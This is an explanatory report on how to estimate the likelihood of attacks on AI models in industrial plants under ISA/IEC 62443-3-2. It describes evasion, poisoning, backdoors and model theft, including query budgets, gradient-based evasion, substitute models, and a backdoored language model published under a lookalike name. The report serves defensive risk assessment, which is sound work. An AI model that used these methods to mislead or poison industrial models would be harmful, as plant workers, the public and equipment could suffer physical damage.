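# Estimating how likely an attack on an industrial AI system is: attacker capability, exposure, model weaknesses, retraining and supplier security

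## What does a threat model of an industrial AI system estimate?

A threat model is a structured description of who might attack a system, which parts they might target, how they would do it and what would happen if they succeeded. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Model Methodology* begins with a list of components, technologies and types of user, and a boundary between the plant's responsibilities and a vendor's. A factory, power plant or water works that uses artificial intelligence faces more conceivable attacks than anyone could defend against equally, so a useful threat model also estimates likelihood, the chance that someone tries a particular attack and succeeds within a stated period, usually a year.

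Industrial AI systems are part of operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes. Much of the hardware and software is the same as in an office. But while an intrusion into an office network mostly causes financial loss and breaches of privacy, one into OT can injure people, pollute a river or damage equipment badly enough to halt production.

### Where AI sits in a plant

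Engineers usually describe a plant with the Purdue Model, which sorts the plant's devices and networks into levels, from the machinery at level 0 to the corporate network at levels 4 and 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies.

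| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | Source of the readings from which predictive models learn |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors and drive machines | A small pre-trained model inside the controller detects anomalies or balances loads |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Quality control: a model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
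| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents improve workflows; other models search plant and office data for threats |

According to CISA, predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The level gives some indication of the consequences. When a model at level 3 recommends a repair date, a person has time to disagree. CISA warns that where AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

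The level is a poorer guide to how easily an attacker can reach the model, because an attacker coming from the internet may be able to bypass the business network, which the levels place between the internet and the plant. Many plants now have an industrial internet of things (IIoT), networked sensors and gateways that send plant data to other systems, often in a cloud. *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a white paper from ISAGCA, an industry alliance for automation security, includes a diagram that places IIoT and cloud services alongside the plant levels as well as above them. Some OT devices also come with AI built in and need an internet connection to work.

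### The path of the data

Suppose a plant wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. CISA uses this fictional case to show how an owner should weigh an AI purchase. Sensors on the generator measure variables such as temperature and vibration, and a gateway collects the readings and passes them to the historian. Engineers match several years of those readings with maintenance records of when parts failed, then train a model to recognise the readings that precede a failure. The trained model receives new readings and sends its forecast to a maintenance planner. In other applications, the output goes directly to a controller, with no person in between.

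The path also loops back, because the plant retrains the model as its processes change. A model that has learned from last year's conditions becomes less accurate, which engineers call drift. In each retraining cycle, the plant collects new data, updates the model, tests it and puts it into service. Ideally, the cycle ends with a release gate, a set of checks that the new version must pass before it replaces the old one.

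An attacker can interfere at several points along this path. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sorts attacks on AI by whether they make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) uses much the same terms: evasion, data poisoning and privacy breach.

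In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input while the model is in use so that its output is wrong, but doesn't change the model itself. In the generator example, the attacker could do this at the sensor, at the gateway or anywhere else between the machine and the model, and a failing bearing might then look healthy.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data or process a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning offers more opportunities than evasion because an attacker can alter data while a plant collects, stores, processes or moves it. The attacker could falsify maintenance records or sensor readings, change the training code, or poison a supplier's model that the plant then adapts to its own equipment. ETSI notes that adapting such a model with local data does not necessarily remove the poisoning. The attacker may want the model to perform badly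 in general, or may want a backdoor, which leaves performance normal except on inputs the attacker has chosen.

A poisoned model does no harm until someone deploys it, so the review before release is a chance to stop the attack. After deployment, the damage is hard to undo because removing the influence of bad data usually requires substantial retraining on data the plant can trust.

Theft extracts the model or the data behind it. An attacker may be able to infer a good deal by sending inputs to a deployed model and studying its answers. Theft can expose trade secrets, and a stolen copy of the model also helps with the next attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can mount a white-box attack, which is generally easier to get right than a black-box attack, where the attacker knows only the model's inputs and outputs. The historian deserves protection for a similar reason, because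 CISA points out that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect.

An attacker's access determines which of these attacks they can attempt. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) distinguishes outsiders, who can only send requests to the model's interface, from insiders, who have authorised access to its data. Outsiders are limited to black-box attacks unless they first break into another system. Insiders can alter what the model learns, within the limits set by the plant's access controls and audit logs.

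CISA recommends "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This is sensible because it prevents an attacker who compromises the cloud service from using it as a permanent route into the plant. However, it doesn't stop the plant from sending false readings to the AI system along with the true ones.

### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood and risk

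Security documents give a few everyday words fixed meanings. The definitions here follow NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which was written for US federal information systems, but they aren't limited to those systems.

A threat is any circumstance or event that could cause harm through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or altered data. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether in software, procedures, management or dependence on outside firms. For AI, *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) lists inadequate training data, unverified software libraries, poor isolation between systems and overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to handle slightly different ones. The consequence, or impact, is the harm that results. Risk combines the consequence with its likelihood,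 and ISAGCA's simplest formula multiplies the two.

For the generator, the threat might be a disgruntled contractor who falsifies maintenance records. The vulnerability is that nobody checks those records before training. The consequence is a missed warning and a week without the generator. The likelihood is the chance that all of this happens in the coming year.

Likelihood itself has two parts, and much confusion comes from running them together. NIST asks assessors to estimate first the chance that someone initiates an attack, then the chance that the attack, once begun, does harm, and only then to combine them. If both parts are probabilities, the combination is a multiplication:

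P(harm within the year) = P(attack tried) × P(attack succeeds, if tried)

If there is a one in ten chance that someone attempts an attack and a one in five chance that the attempt works, the likelihood of a successful attack is one in fifty.

Research on attacks against AI deals almost entirely with the right-hand term. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for ranking the risks to a machine-learning system, derives what it calls likelihood from how far the system meets the conditions an attack needs and how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. Neither factor measures whether anybody will try the attack. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* warns that a feasibility score "must not be interpreted as probability, likelihood, or forecast of occurrence". This warning should be used more widely, because an attack that works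 nine times in ten in a laboratory can still be very unlikely at a particular plant if nobody has a reason to mount it or there is an easier way to do the same damage.

NIST calls that last possibility threat shifting. Attackers respond to defences by waiting, choosing another victim, spending more or changing method, and they tend to take the easiest route. The likelihoods in a threat model therefore depend on one another. If a plant makes its model very hard to poison, it may raise the chance that the same attacker steals an engineer's password and stops the generator directly.

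If the password thief uses AI to write the email that tricks the engineer, that is still not an attack on an AI system, and a threat model has to distinguish attacks that use AI from attacks on AI. ETSI treats AI as both a possible target and a possible tool of the attacker. It argues that AI as a tool mostly raises the likelihood of an attack rather than its impact, because a valve forced open does the same damage whether a person or an AI planned the intrusion. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that AI creates no new categories of OT attack but amplifies behaviours that already mattered, such as gathering public information about a plant, writing plausible messages to its staff, and linking several small weaknesses into a usable route.

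So attackers may use AI even if the plant doesn't, and they don't need it to compromise a plant that does. In this report, "evasion" always means changing a model's input, although in writing on AI-assisted intrusion it usually means that the intruder avoids detection.

### How the ISA/IEC 62443-3-2 assessment works

ISA/IEC 62443 is the main family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-2, released in February 2020, sets out what an owner must do to assess risk but does not prescribe a method, so organisations supply their own. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, pairs Part 3-2 with catalogues of known attack techniques such as MITRE ATT&CK.

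The owner first draws a boundary around the "system under consideration". This system extends from the field sensors up to the buffer network between plant and office, and includes IIoT and cloud services if they perform functions for the plant. If a vendor's training server produces the model that advises the operators, leaving it out removes most of the opportunities for poisoning from the analysis, even if the server is in another country.

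The assessors next carry out an initial assessment, in which they assume the attack succeeds, setting its likelihood to one, and estimate only how bad the worst case would be. This screening is quick and needs no knowledge of attackers. The owner then divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the channels between them. If the worst case is already tolerable, the owner can skip the detailed assessment. ISAGCA does not expect this to happen often, because the consequences would have to be so mild that the plant would not need safety systems.

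The detailed assessment goes zone by zone, and here likelihood becomes a real estimate. For each zone the assessors:

1. list the threats, the vulnerabilities and the consequences;
2. estimate the unmitigated likelihood, as if there were no countermeasures, and from it the unmitigated risk;
3. set a target security level, a grade from 1 to 4 for the strength of attacker that the zone must withstand;
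4. if the risk is more than the company tolerates, credit the countermeasures that exist and estimate likelihood and impact again;
5. compare the remaining, or residual, risk with what the company tolerates, and add countermeasures until it is low enough.

ISAGCA prints an example of the scales that a company might use. An attack is "certain" if it would occur more than once in ten years, "likely" between once in ten and once in 1,000 years, "possible" down to once in 10,000, "unlikely" down to once in 100,000 and "remote" beyond that. An outage of more than seven days at one site falls in the worst of three severity classes. (The example matrix and the example scale number their rows in opposite directions, so a plant that borrows both has to flip one.)

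Suppose that, without countermeasures, the assessors expect an attack causing such an outage once in 200 years. This counts as likely, and the matrix rates the risk high. If the company tolerates a medium risk, the likelihood has to fall to "unlikely", and a hundredfold reduction, to once in 20,000 years, would be enough. The example assumes that each security level reduces the likelihood by roughly a factor of ten, so the zone needs security level 2.

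The arithmetic is easy once the likelihood of an attack has been estimated, but that estimate is hard to make. Patrick O'Brien, an engineer at the safety firm exida, writes in ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2* that good records of past incidents are lacking, so some experts would leave likelihood at one in the detailed assessment too. For estimating it, O'Brien suggests asking whether the attacker is inside or outside the company, whether the attack takes special skill, and whether it would take the resources of a state. A more detailed list of threats doesn't replace answers to these questions. O'Brien has seen owners receive a list of more than 300 possible ways in, which overwhelmed the plant staff whose knowledge the assessment needed.

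Countermeasures affect the second estimate in different ways. A firewall reduces the chance that an attacker gets in, and reviewing its logs raises the chance that someone catches them before they finish. A mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of the model's output, though it changes neither of those chances. This kind of countermeasure is especially valuable for AI systems because it works even if the assessors have badly misjudged how easily an attacker can mislead the model.

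### Five factors that move the estimate

Neither the standard nor the NIST guide explains how to estimate likelihood for a system that learns. An estimate can start from five factors: attacker capability, exposure, model weaknesses, retraining and supplier security. These do not all affect the same part of the estimate.

An attacker's capability affects both how likely they are to attempt an attack and how likely it is to succeed, because people seldom attempt what they know is beyond them, and success depends on skill, time and equipment. Exposure, the set of routes by which an attacker can reach the model, its data or its updates, also affects both, because opportunists try what they can find and nobody succeeds without a way in. How easily a class of model is misled affects almost only the chance of success, since an outsider often cannot tell what kind of model a plant runs.

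Retraining frequency also affects whether an attack succeeds, mainly in the case of poisoning. When Shapira and colleagues matched attacks to the conditions they need, they listed retraining frequency as relevant to many poisoning and backdoor attacks but to no evasion attacks. Supplier maturity, meaning how consistently a supplier follows defined security practices, mainly affects whether attacks through a component, an update or a pre-trained model succeed. It may also affect attempts, because a weak supplier with many customers is an attractive target.

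The five factors leave out the attacker's intent. NIST bases the likelihood of a hostile act on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. The factors cover capability directly and targeting only partly, through exposure and supplier maturity. Two waterworks with the same equipment, vendor and retraining schedule would receive the same ratings, even if one served a city at war. To estimate likelihood, assessors have to judge separately who would want to harm the plant and how strongly.

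## How often have industrial AI systems been attacked, and can likelihood be estimated at all?

There appears to be no well-documented public case of someone deliberately misleading or poisoning a model that runs in a factory, power plant or waterworks. Assessors therefore lack a base rate, meaning how often such attacks have happened to comparable systems. Normally they would start from a base rate and adjust it to fit the case.

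Attacks on the plants themselves are better documented. The October 2026 release notes for the ATT&CK catalogue, in *Updates* (2026) by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, list new campaigns against US water utilities. These intrusions matter to a threat model because someone inside the network may be able to reach an AI model's data. But someone who stops a pump through its controller has not attacked a model, even if the waterworks uses one to forecast demand. Counting that intrusion as an attack on AI would inflate the estimated rate of evasion and poisoning.

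Even for ordinary intrusions, the rate depends heavily on what counts as an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a UK government finding that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. It also cites the security firm Check Point, which reported an average of 1,925 attacks per organisation per week in early 2025, or about 100,000 a year. Totals rise quickly if phishing emails and automated scans are counted. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of how likely someone is to poison a maintenance model.

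### What the incident collections contain

The main catalogue of attacks on AI is MITRE ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK that lists attack techniques and illustrates them with case studies. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and EC-Council, a training body for security professionals, has since counted 57. The catalogue would have grown even if attackers had done nothing new, so this increase doesn't mean that attacks rose by the same proportion. MITRE began monthly releases, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project with 16 organisations, including Siemens, that contributed more than 20 case studies and concentrated on language models and AI agents.

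In the July 2026 edition of the data from MITRE (2026), seven of the eight cases numbered 19 to 26 are researchers' demonstrations, although EC-Council calls the entries "real-world case studies". In one, researchers altered a language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then published it under a name one letter away from the original's. Its accuracy on a test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. In another, researchers showed that outsiders could have replaced part of a web-scale training dataset, and that poisoning 0.01% of the data would have been enough.

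Only one of the eight cases involved real intruders, and none took place in a plant. In that one case, researchers found cryptocurrency-mining software and remote-access tools on computing clusters that ran AI workloads and were open to the internet. Intruders with that access could have copied or replaced models, but the mining software suggests that at least some wanted the computing power.

ATLAS does include costly attacks on models, such as one on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million (MITRE, 2023). In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report on a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, researchers, lawyers and officials. Participants expected attacks mainly where criminals could profit or a state could gain a strategic advantage. A model that schedules generator repairs offers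 a thief little to steal, so for many plants strategic advantage, extortion and grudges probably matter more as motives than theft.

Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence for its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or on a realistic AI system. It is "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

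These grades are useful for sorting a long list, but they don't measure frequency. One incident anywhere is enough for a technique to be graded "realized", and further incidents don't change the grade. That incident may also have involved a very different kind of system. MITRE grades the acquisition of public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as realized and lists it as relevant to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but it grades the narrower technique of acquiring datasets as only demonstrated. Before a plant raises its rating because of a grade, its assessors should look up the incident behind it and check whether the victim's system resembled theirs.

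Other collections have the same limits. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and other sources, so their sample also mixes crimes with demonstrations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) covers 36 incidents of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a language model reads. Three date from 2023 and 21 from 2025 and 2026, and the incidents again include demonstrations. The categories include coding assistants, browsers and business software, but none is industrial. The AI Incident Database is even less suitable for estimating attack rates because, as Musser and colleagues point out, it relies on public reports and mostly covers failures and misuse, not deliberate manipulation.

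### What practitioners have reported

Surveys can reveal incidents that never became public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with AI, recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based systems or workflows.

Most of those 24 did not describe an attack on a model. Nine answers were too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security incidents such as stolen computing power. Of the remaining five (3.6% of the sample), three described evasion and two described poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

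In the poisoning case most relevant to a plant, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. They needed no knowledge of machine learning. The industrial equivalent is a disgruntled contractor who falsifies maintenance records.

The 3.6% figure is unsuitable as a yearly likelihood in a threat model because the question had no time limit, the respondents were volunteers, and the largest groups worked in healthcare and IT security. Asked about the next 12 months, 17.2% of respondents rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems as high or very high, and 49.6% as low or very low. Sector, company size and experience with AI did not predict who had experienced a circumvention, but with only 24 positive answers, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

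A second survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), covered opportunity. It compared the access that published attacks assume with the access that 271 practitioners said outsiders had. About 9% of respondents worked for car makers or their suppliers. The shares below are of all respondents, including the quarter or so who left at least one access question unanswered.

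| What outsiders could reach | Attack this permits | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |
| Training data and the inputs of the deployed model | Backdoor | 4.7% |
| The model itself and its inputs | White-box evasion | 4.1% |
| The inputs, without access to the model | Black-box evasion | 34.6% |

Direct access was therefore uncommon for every attack except black-box evasion. Indirect access was more common, since 48.1% of respondents adapted third-party models, and an attacker who poisons one of these models does not need access to the company's own data.

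The survey also found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would have in practice. Of 16 poisoning studies it compared with practice, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents drew that proportion of their data from public sources. Evasion studies typically needed 100 to 1,000 queries to the model, while real systems tended to allow none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. An assessor who uses a success rate from an experiment should first check that the plant would give an attacker the same access.

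Grosse and colleagues suggest that few incidents may have come to light partly because only a small share of settings is vulnerable. This is reasonable, so low incident counts may partly reflect a low rate of attacks. But the survey covered only the routes that practitioners knew about, and an intruder already inside a company's network has more routes available.

No later survey appears to have published a comparable incident rate. Sources from 2025 and 2026 mostly add evidence of concern about attacks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Meta's warning to investors about prompt injection. It also quotes the security requirements of GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power plants and grids. Those requirements oblige third parties to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors. A company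 can reasonably write such a clause without having suffered an attack, so the clause is weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

### Why few reports do not show few attacks

An attack enters the record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and tells others. Each of these steps often fails.

Musser and colleagues explain that attacks on AI are difficult to detect because some are visible only to people who understand machine learning, and many security teams have nobody who does. Companies also lack a standard way to keep track of their models and datasets. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack, the answers spread symmetrically around 50, and the researchers concluded that they contained too little information to analyse.

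Recognizing an attack is even harder, because a successful attack on a model looks much like an ordinary error. If a plant's model fails to warn of a worn bearing, the engineers will probably suspect drift and retrain the model on newer data. Unless they keep the old version and its inputs, they also discard any evidence of an attack. An ordinary error can also look like an attack. One respondent to the 2022 survey described a case that resembled poisoning because a common family of malware had distorted a model's training, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

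Even a company that recognises an attack may keep it quiet. The workshop participants said that organisations rarely shared such information and had no trusted forum for doing so. Companies in the US were also under little legal pressure to share it, since no comprehensive cybersecurity law placed clear obligations on most of them. A duty to report serious outages would also miss any attack that the plant had recorded as a model error. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) has since set up a scheme for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised reports. This should help its members, but because the reports are protected, they don't give outsiders a base rate.

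Outside researchers have had few places to report weaknesses either. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' policies for receiving vulnerability reports. The first policy to mention AI dates from late 2018, although public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012. Vendors were quicker to cover prompt injection than model theft, so the record probably covers chatbots better than models that process a plant's sensor data.

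A record with no attacks establishes little about how likely they are. If *n* similar plants each watch their models for a year and none suffers an attack, the yearly likelihood per plant could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A year without attacks at 300 plants would therefore rule out only likelihoods much above 1%. The ISAGCA example needed a likelihood of once in 20,000 years to reach a tolerable risk. Supporting that figure would take 60,000 plant-years with no recorded attack, or 600,000 if plants notice only one attack in ten.

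Nobody has records that extensive for industrial AI. The records for industrial AI may one day show whether attacks are common, but they probably won't be enough to distinguish "unlikely" from "remote" on the likelihood scales companies use.

### Setting likelihood to one

The ISA/IEC 62443-3-2 assessment calls for a likelihood anyway. Patrick O'Brien, writing for ISAGCA, notes that in ordinary safety engineering a control engineer may design for a leak that is tolerable once in 10,000 years, while security staff face hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions a year. Some experts would set every likelihood to one and rank threats by consequence alone, while others make conservative estimates from the skill and access that an attack requires. O'Brien says either approach should give an accurate picture of relative risk, so that the plant spends its resources where they do the most good.

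Setting likelihood to one is quick, and it prevents assessors from dismissing an attack merely because they have never heard of one. It also suits plant engineers, who usually know much more about what happens when a valve opens at the wrong moment than about who might want to open it. Finally, it encourages assessors to favour protections that limit the consequences, such as mechanical relief valves.

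Setting every threat's likelihood to one is a seriously flawed way to rank threats, though, because it assumes that all attacks are equally likely. The pessimism doesn't affect the ranking, which would be the same if every likelihood were set to one in a million.

Suppose one attack would cost a plant $10 million and is expected to succeed once in 1,000 years, while another would cost $1 million and is expected to succeed once in 20 years. The expected losses are $10,000 and $50,000 a year, so the second deserves more attention. If both likelihoods were set to one, the first would look ten times worse. Two attacks with the same consequence would also rank equally, even if one required a stolen password and the other required full knowledge of the model and control of several sensors.

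The method also can't account for most security measures. If the likelihood stays at one, the calculated risk is the same with or without a firewall. The assessment could then show that a plant had done enough only if the plant had also reduced the consequences of an attack.

### Estimating from skill and access

Conservative estimates avoid these problems if skill and access distinguish likely attacks from unlikely ones. There is some support for access in the 2023 survey, where the conditions for black-box evasion were about eight times as common as those for white-box evasion. Assessors who rated the two equally would ignore a difference they could check at their own plant.

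Skill is a less reliable guide to risk. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed real attacks in which the attackers used AI. They concluded that the patterns challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication indicates how much risk they pose. An estimate based on skill and access also leaves out motive, which assessors have to judge separately.

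Cautious estimates can distort the ranking of attacks. If an assessor doubles every probability to be safe, an attack with one uncertain step comes out twice as likely as it should, but an attack with four such steps comes out sixteen times as likely. This inflates the likelihood of the four-step attack eightfold relative to the one-step attack. It is better to make a best estimate for each step, state a range around the result, and apply the safety margin once at the end.

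The choice between the two methods depends on whether threats differ in likelihood by more than the assessors' error. In the example above, the order of the two attacks reverses if the assessors misjudge the ratio of their likelihoods by more than a factor of five, so assessors who can't be more accurate than that can't tell which attack should come first. But an attack that needs only an exposed login page may well be a hundred times more likely than one that needs months of inside access, and even rough estimates can then put them in the right order.

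On balance, estimating is the better method for ranking, as long as assessors use broad bands and don't claim to know a rate. Setting likelihood to one makes sense in the initial screening, where the standard already does this. It also makes sense wherever an attack could kill people, because a plant should not leave out a physical safeguard based on a guess about attackers.

### Would two assessors give the same answer?

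An estimate is of little use if it depends mainly on who made it, so assessors usually use a shared scoring form such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software weakness on a fixed set of properties. The participants in the 2022 workshop thought that CVSS and similar tools were probably broad enough to handle many AI vulnerabilities. However, Musser and colleagues warn that assessing these vulnerabilities takes expertise that security staff may not have. They also note deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. For example, a person who puts on sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system without attacking it. Two assessors using the same form may therefore still interpret its questions differently.

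In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, in which altered training data would somehow delete a model after training. Respondents correctly rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Experts asked to rate a list of plausible-sounding attacks will therefore give some high scores whatever the list contains.

Two of the researchers independently sorted the respondents' reasons for thinking each attack relevant or irrelevant, then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 for reasons why an attack was relevant and from 0.53 to 0.69 for reasons why it was irrelevant, and for each of the four attacks it was lower for the reasons why it was irrelevant. The researchers regarded this as substantial agreement. But sorting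 written answers is easier than forecasting an attack, and they had developed the categories together over four rounds of discussion. Assessors meeting for a one-day workshop at a plant will probably agree less.

A plant can easily measure how much its own assessors disagree by having two or more people score the same ten or so threats separately, before any discussion, and write down the access, skill and motive they assumed. If their scores for a threat differ by one band, the plant can run the calculation with both scores and see whether the decision changes. If the scores differ by three bands, the assessors probably imagined different attacks, and averaging the scores would hide that.

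## How capable must an attacker be, now that AI supplies some of the skill?

The security levels in ISA/IEC 62443 describe the means, resources, skills and motivation of the attacker that a zone must withstand.

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
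| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

Level 1 covers accidents, such as a technician connecting an infected laptop to the wrong network. At level 2, someone attacks on purpose but uses widely available tools and gives up fairly easily. Levels 3 and 4 assume an attacker who knows industrial control systems, and they differ in how much money, time and determination that attacker has.

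The scale works well if the four properties rise together, as they tended to when learning how a controller works took years. AI can raise some of them without the others. For example, an opportunist with a capable model may have the specialised skills of level 3 but the motivation of level 2. For such an attacker, it makes sense to set the zone's target by means and skills, because the defences have to withstand those, and to use motivation to estimate how likely an attempt is.

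The grading also affects the arithmetic. In the ISAGCA example, level 2 protection was enough because it cut the expected frequency of an attack by a factor of 100, from once in 200 years to once in 20,000. If AI helped more attackers get past that protection, and the factor fell to 30, the assessors would expect an attack once in 6,000 years. That counts as "possible", not "unlikely", so the zone would need level 3. Nobody appears to have measured the real factor, with or without AI.

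### Who the attackers are

Assessors also sort attackers by type, because the type suggests a motive and a starting position. An employee or contractor with a grudge already has a login and knows the process, but may know little about networks or machine learning. Opportunists, including some political activists, attack whatever systems they find exposed. Criminal groups mostly want a ransom, so they need to stop production and have little reason to be subtle. A state can spend months preparing and may want access that it can save for a crisis.

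For systems that learn, ETSI adds a list of roles: data owner, model provider, training-data provider, service consumer and outsider. One person can hold several roles. ETSI defines an outsider as anyone who can influence the system's inputs, even incidentally, and its examples include guests and insider threats. The label is confusing because it covers insiders, but the definition is useful because a visitor who can touch a vibration sensor may be better placed to mislead a maintenance model than a skilled intruder on another continent.

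### Three kinds of skill

Attacks on industrial AI draw on three skills that people usually learn separately. The first is getting into a network and moving through it to the right machine. The second is understanding the physical process, including what happens when a valve closes, which safety devices respond and what the operators will notice. The third is manipulating a model so that it gives the wrong answer. The ratings in this table are rough judgements for a typical plant.

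| Attack | Entering a network | Understanding the process | Manipulating a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a pump through an exposed controller | Some | Little | None |
| Damage a turbine without alerting the operators | Much | Much | None |
| Falsify maintenance records as an employee | None | Some | Little |
| Copy a model from a vendor's server | Much | Little | Little |
| Make a failing bearing look healthy by altering live readings | Much | Much | Some to much |

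Attackers can do serious harm with little knowledge of the industrial process they target. In the summer of 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted drinking water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, they changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, and some utilities had to briefly suspend water service or deal with sewage floods. Locking operators out of a control screen takes much less understanding than working out how to make a particular tank overflow.

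An attack fails if the attacker lacks any skill it needs. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of managing the network part of an attack, 20% for the industrial process and 10% for the AI model, and that these chances are independent. An attack needing all three skills succeeds 1% of the time, and one needing only network skill succeeds 50% of the time. If AI raises the network chance to 90%, those rates rise to 1.8% and 90%. Both attacks become 1.8 times as likely to succeed, so their order stays the same. But both become more likely relative to an employee falsifying records, which takes no network skill.

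### What the attacker has to know about the model

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to an input *x* that is small enough to pass as normal but makes the model's output *f*(*x* + δ) wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate its gradient, which shows how much the output would shift if each reading changed slightly. Free software does this calculation. The hard part is getting the parameters and the code that scales and filters the readings before they reach the model. This usually requires breaking into the plant or its vendor, although some products ship with the model inside.

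A black-box attacker doesn't need the model's parameters but has to learn about the model another way, for example by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. The evasion studies that Grosse and colleagues reviewed typically needed 100 to 1,000 queries. If a maintenance model issues one forecast an hour, that would take about 4 to 42 days, during which the attacker would have to alter live readings and see each forecast. The attacker could instead train a substitute model on data from similar machines and hope that inputs that mislead the substitute also mislead the original. This avoids the queries, but the attacker can't be sure those inputs will work until the real attack.

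Many attackers would have partial knowledge of the system. Someone who has bought the same monitoring product may know its design and which sensors it reads, but not the parameters it learned at a particular plant.

White-box attacks require access more than expertise. An employee who can read the folder where the plant keeps its models has met the hardest condition, and an AI coding assistant could plausibly help with the rest. Assessors who assume that white-box attacks require an expert will underestimate the threat from that employee.

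In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers weigh effort and expense against benefits and mostly use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning. In one of their case studies, phishing pages got past a commercial detector with simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They also point out that the model is one part of a larger system, so an attacker may do better to go around it. For example, a saboteur who can already send commands to a pump has little reason to mislead the model that predicts when the pump will fail.

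This is a strong argument for rating elaborate attacks on models as less likely than ordinary intrusions, but it has limits. Phishers attack constantly and for money, whereas a state may attack a power plant once and care a great deal about staying undetected. Also, defenders can only study attacks that somebody noticed.

AI weakens the argument further by making elaborate attacks cheaper. Suppose a simple attack costs $1,000 and an elaborate one costs $100,000. An attacker would choose the elaborate one only if its advantages, such as stealth, were worth an extra $99,000. If AI made both ten times cheaper, the elaborate attack would still cost 100 times as much, but its advantages would need to be worth only $9,900. More attackers would then choose it, though most would still prefer the simple one.

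### What attackers have done with AI

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned US plants in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts against these widely used controllers and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers found targets with commercial internet-scanning services and looked for controllers with outdated software or poor protection. The most heavily targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

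The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. This affects the security levels because knowledge of a particular controller is what distinguishes level 3 skills from level 2 skills. But AI made it easier to exploit weaknesses that already existed. The attackers relied on public information, known vulnerabilities and default or weak passwords, and the agencies described the danger as applying to controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks.

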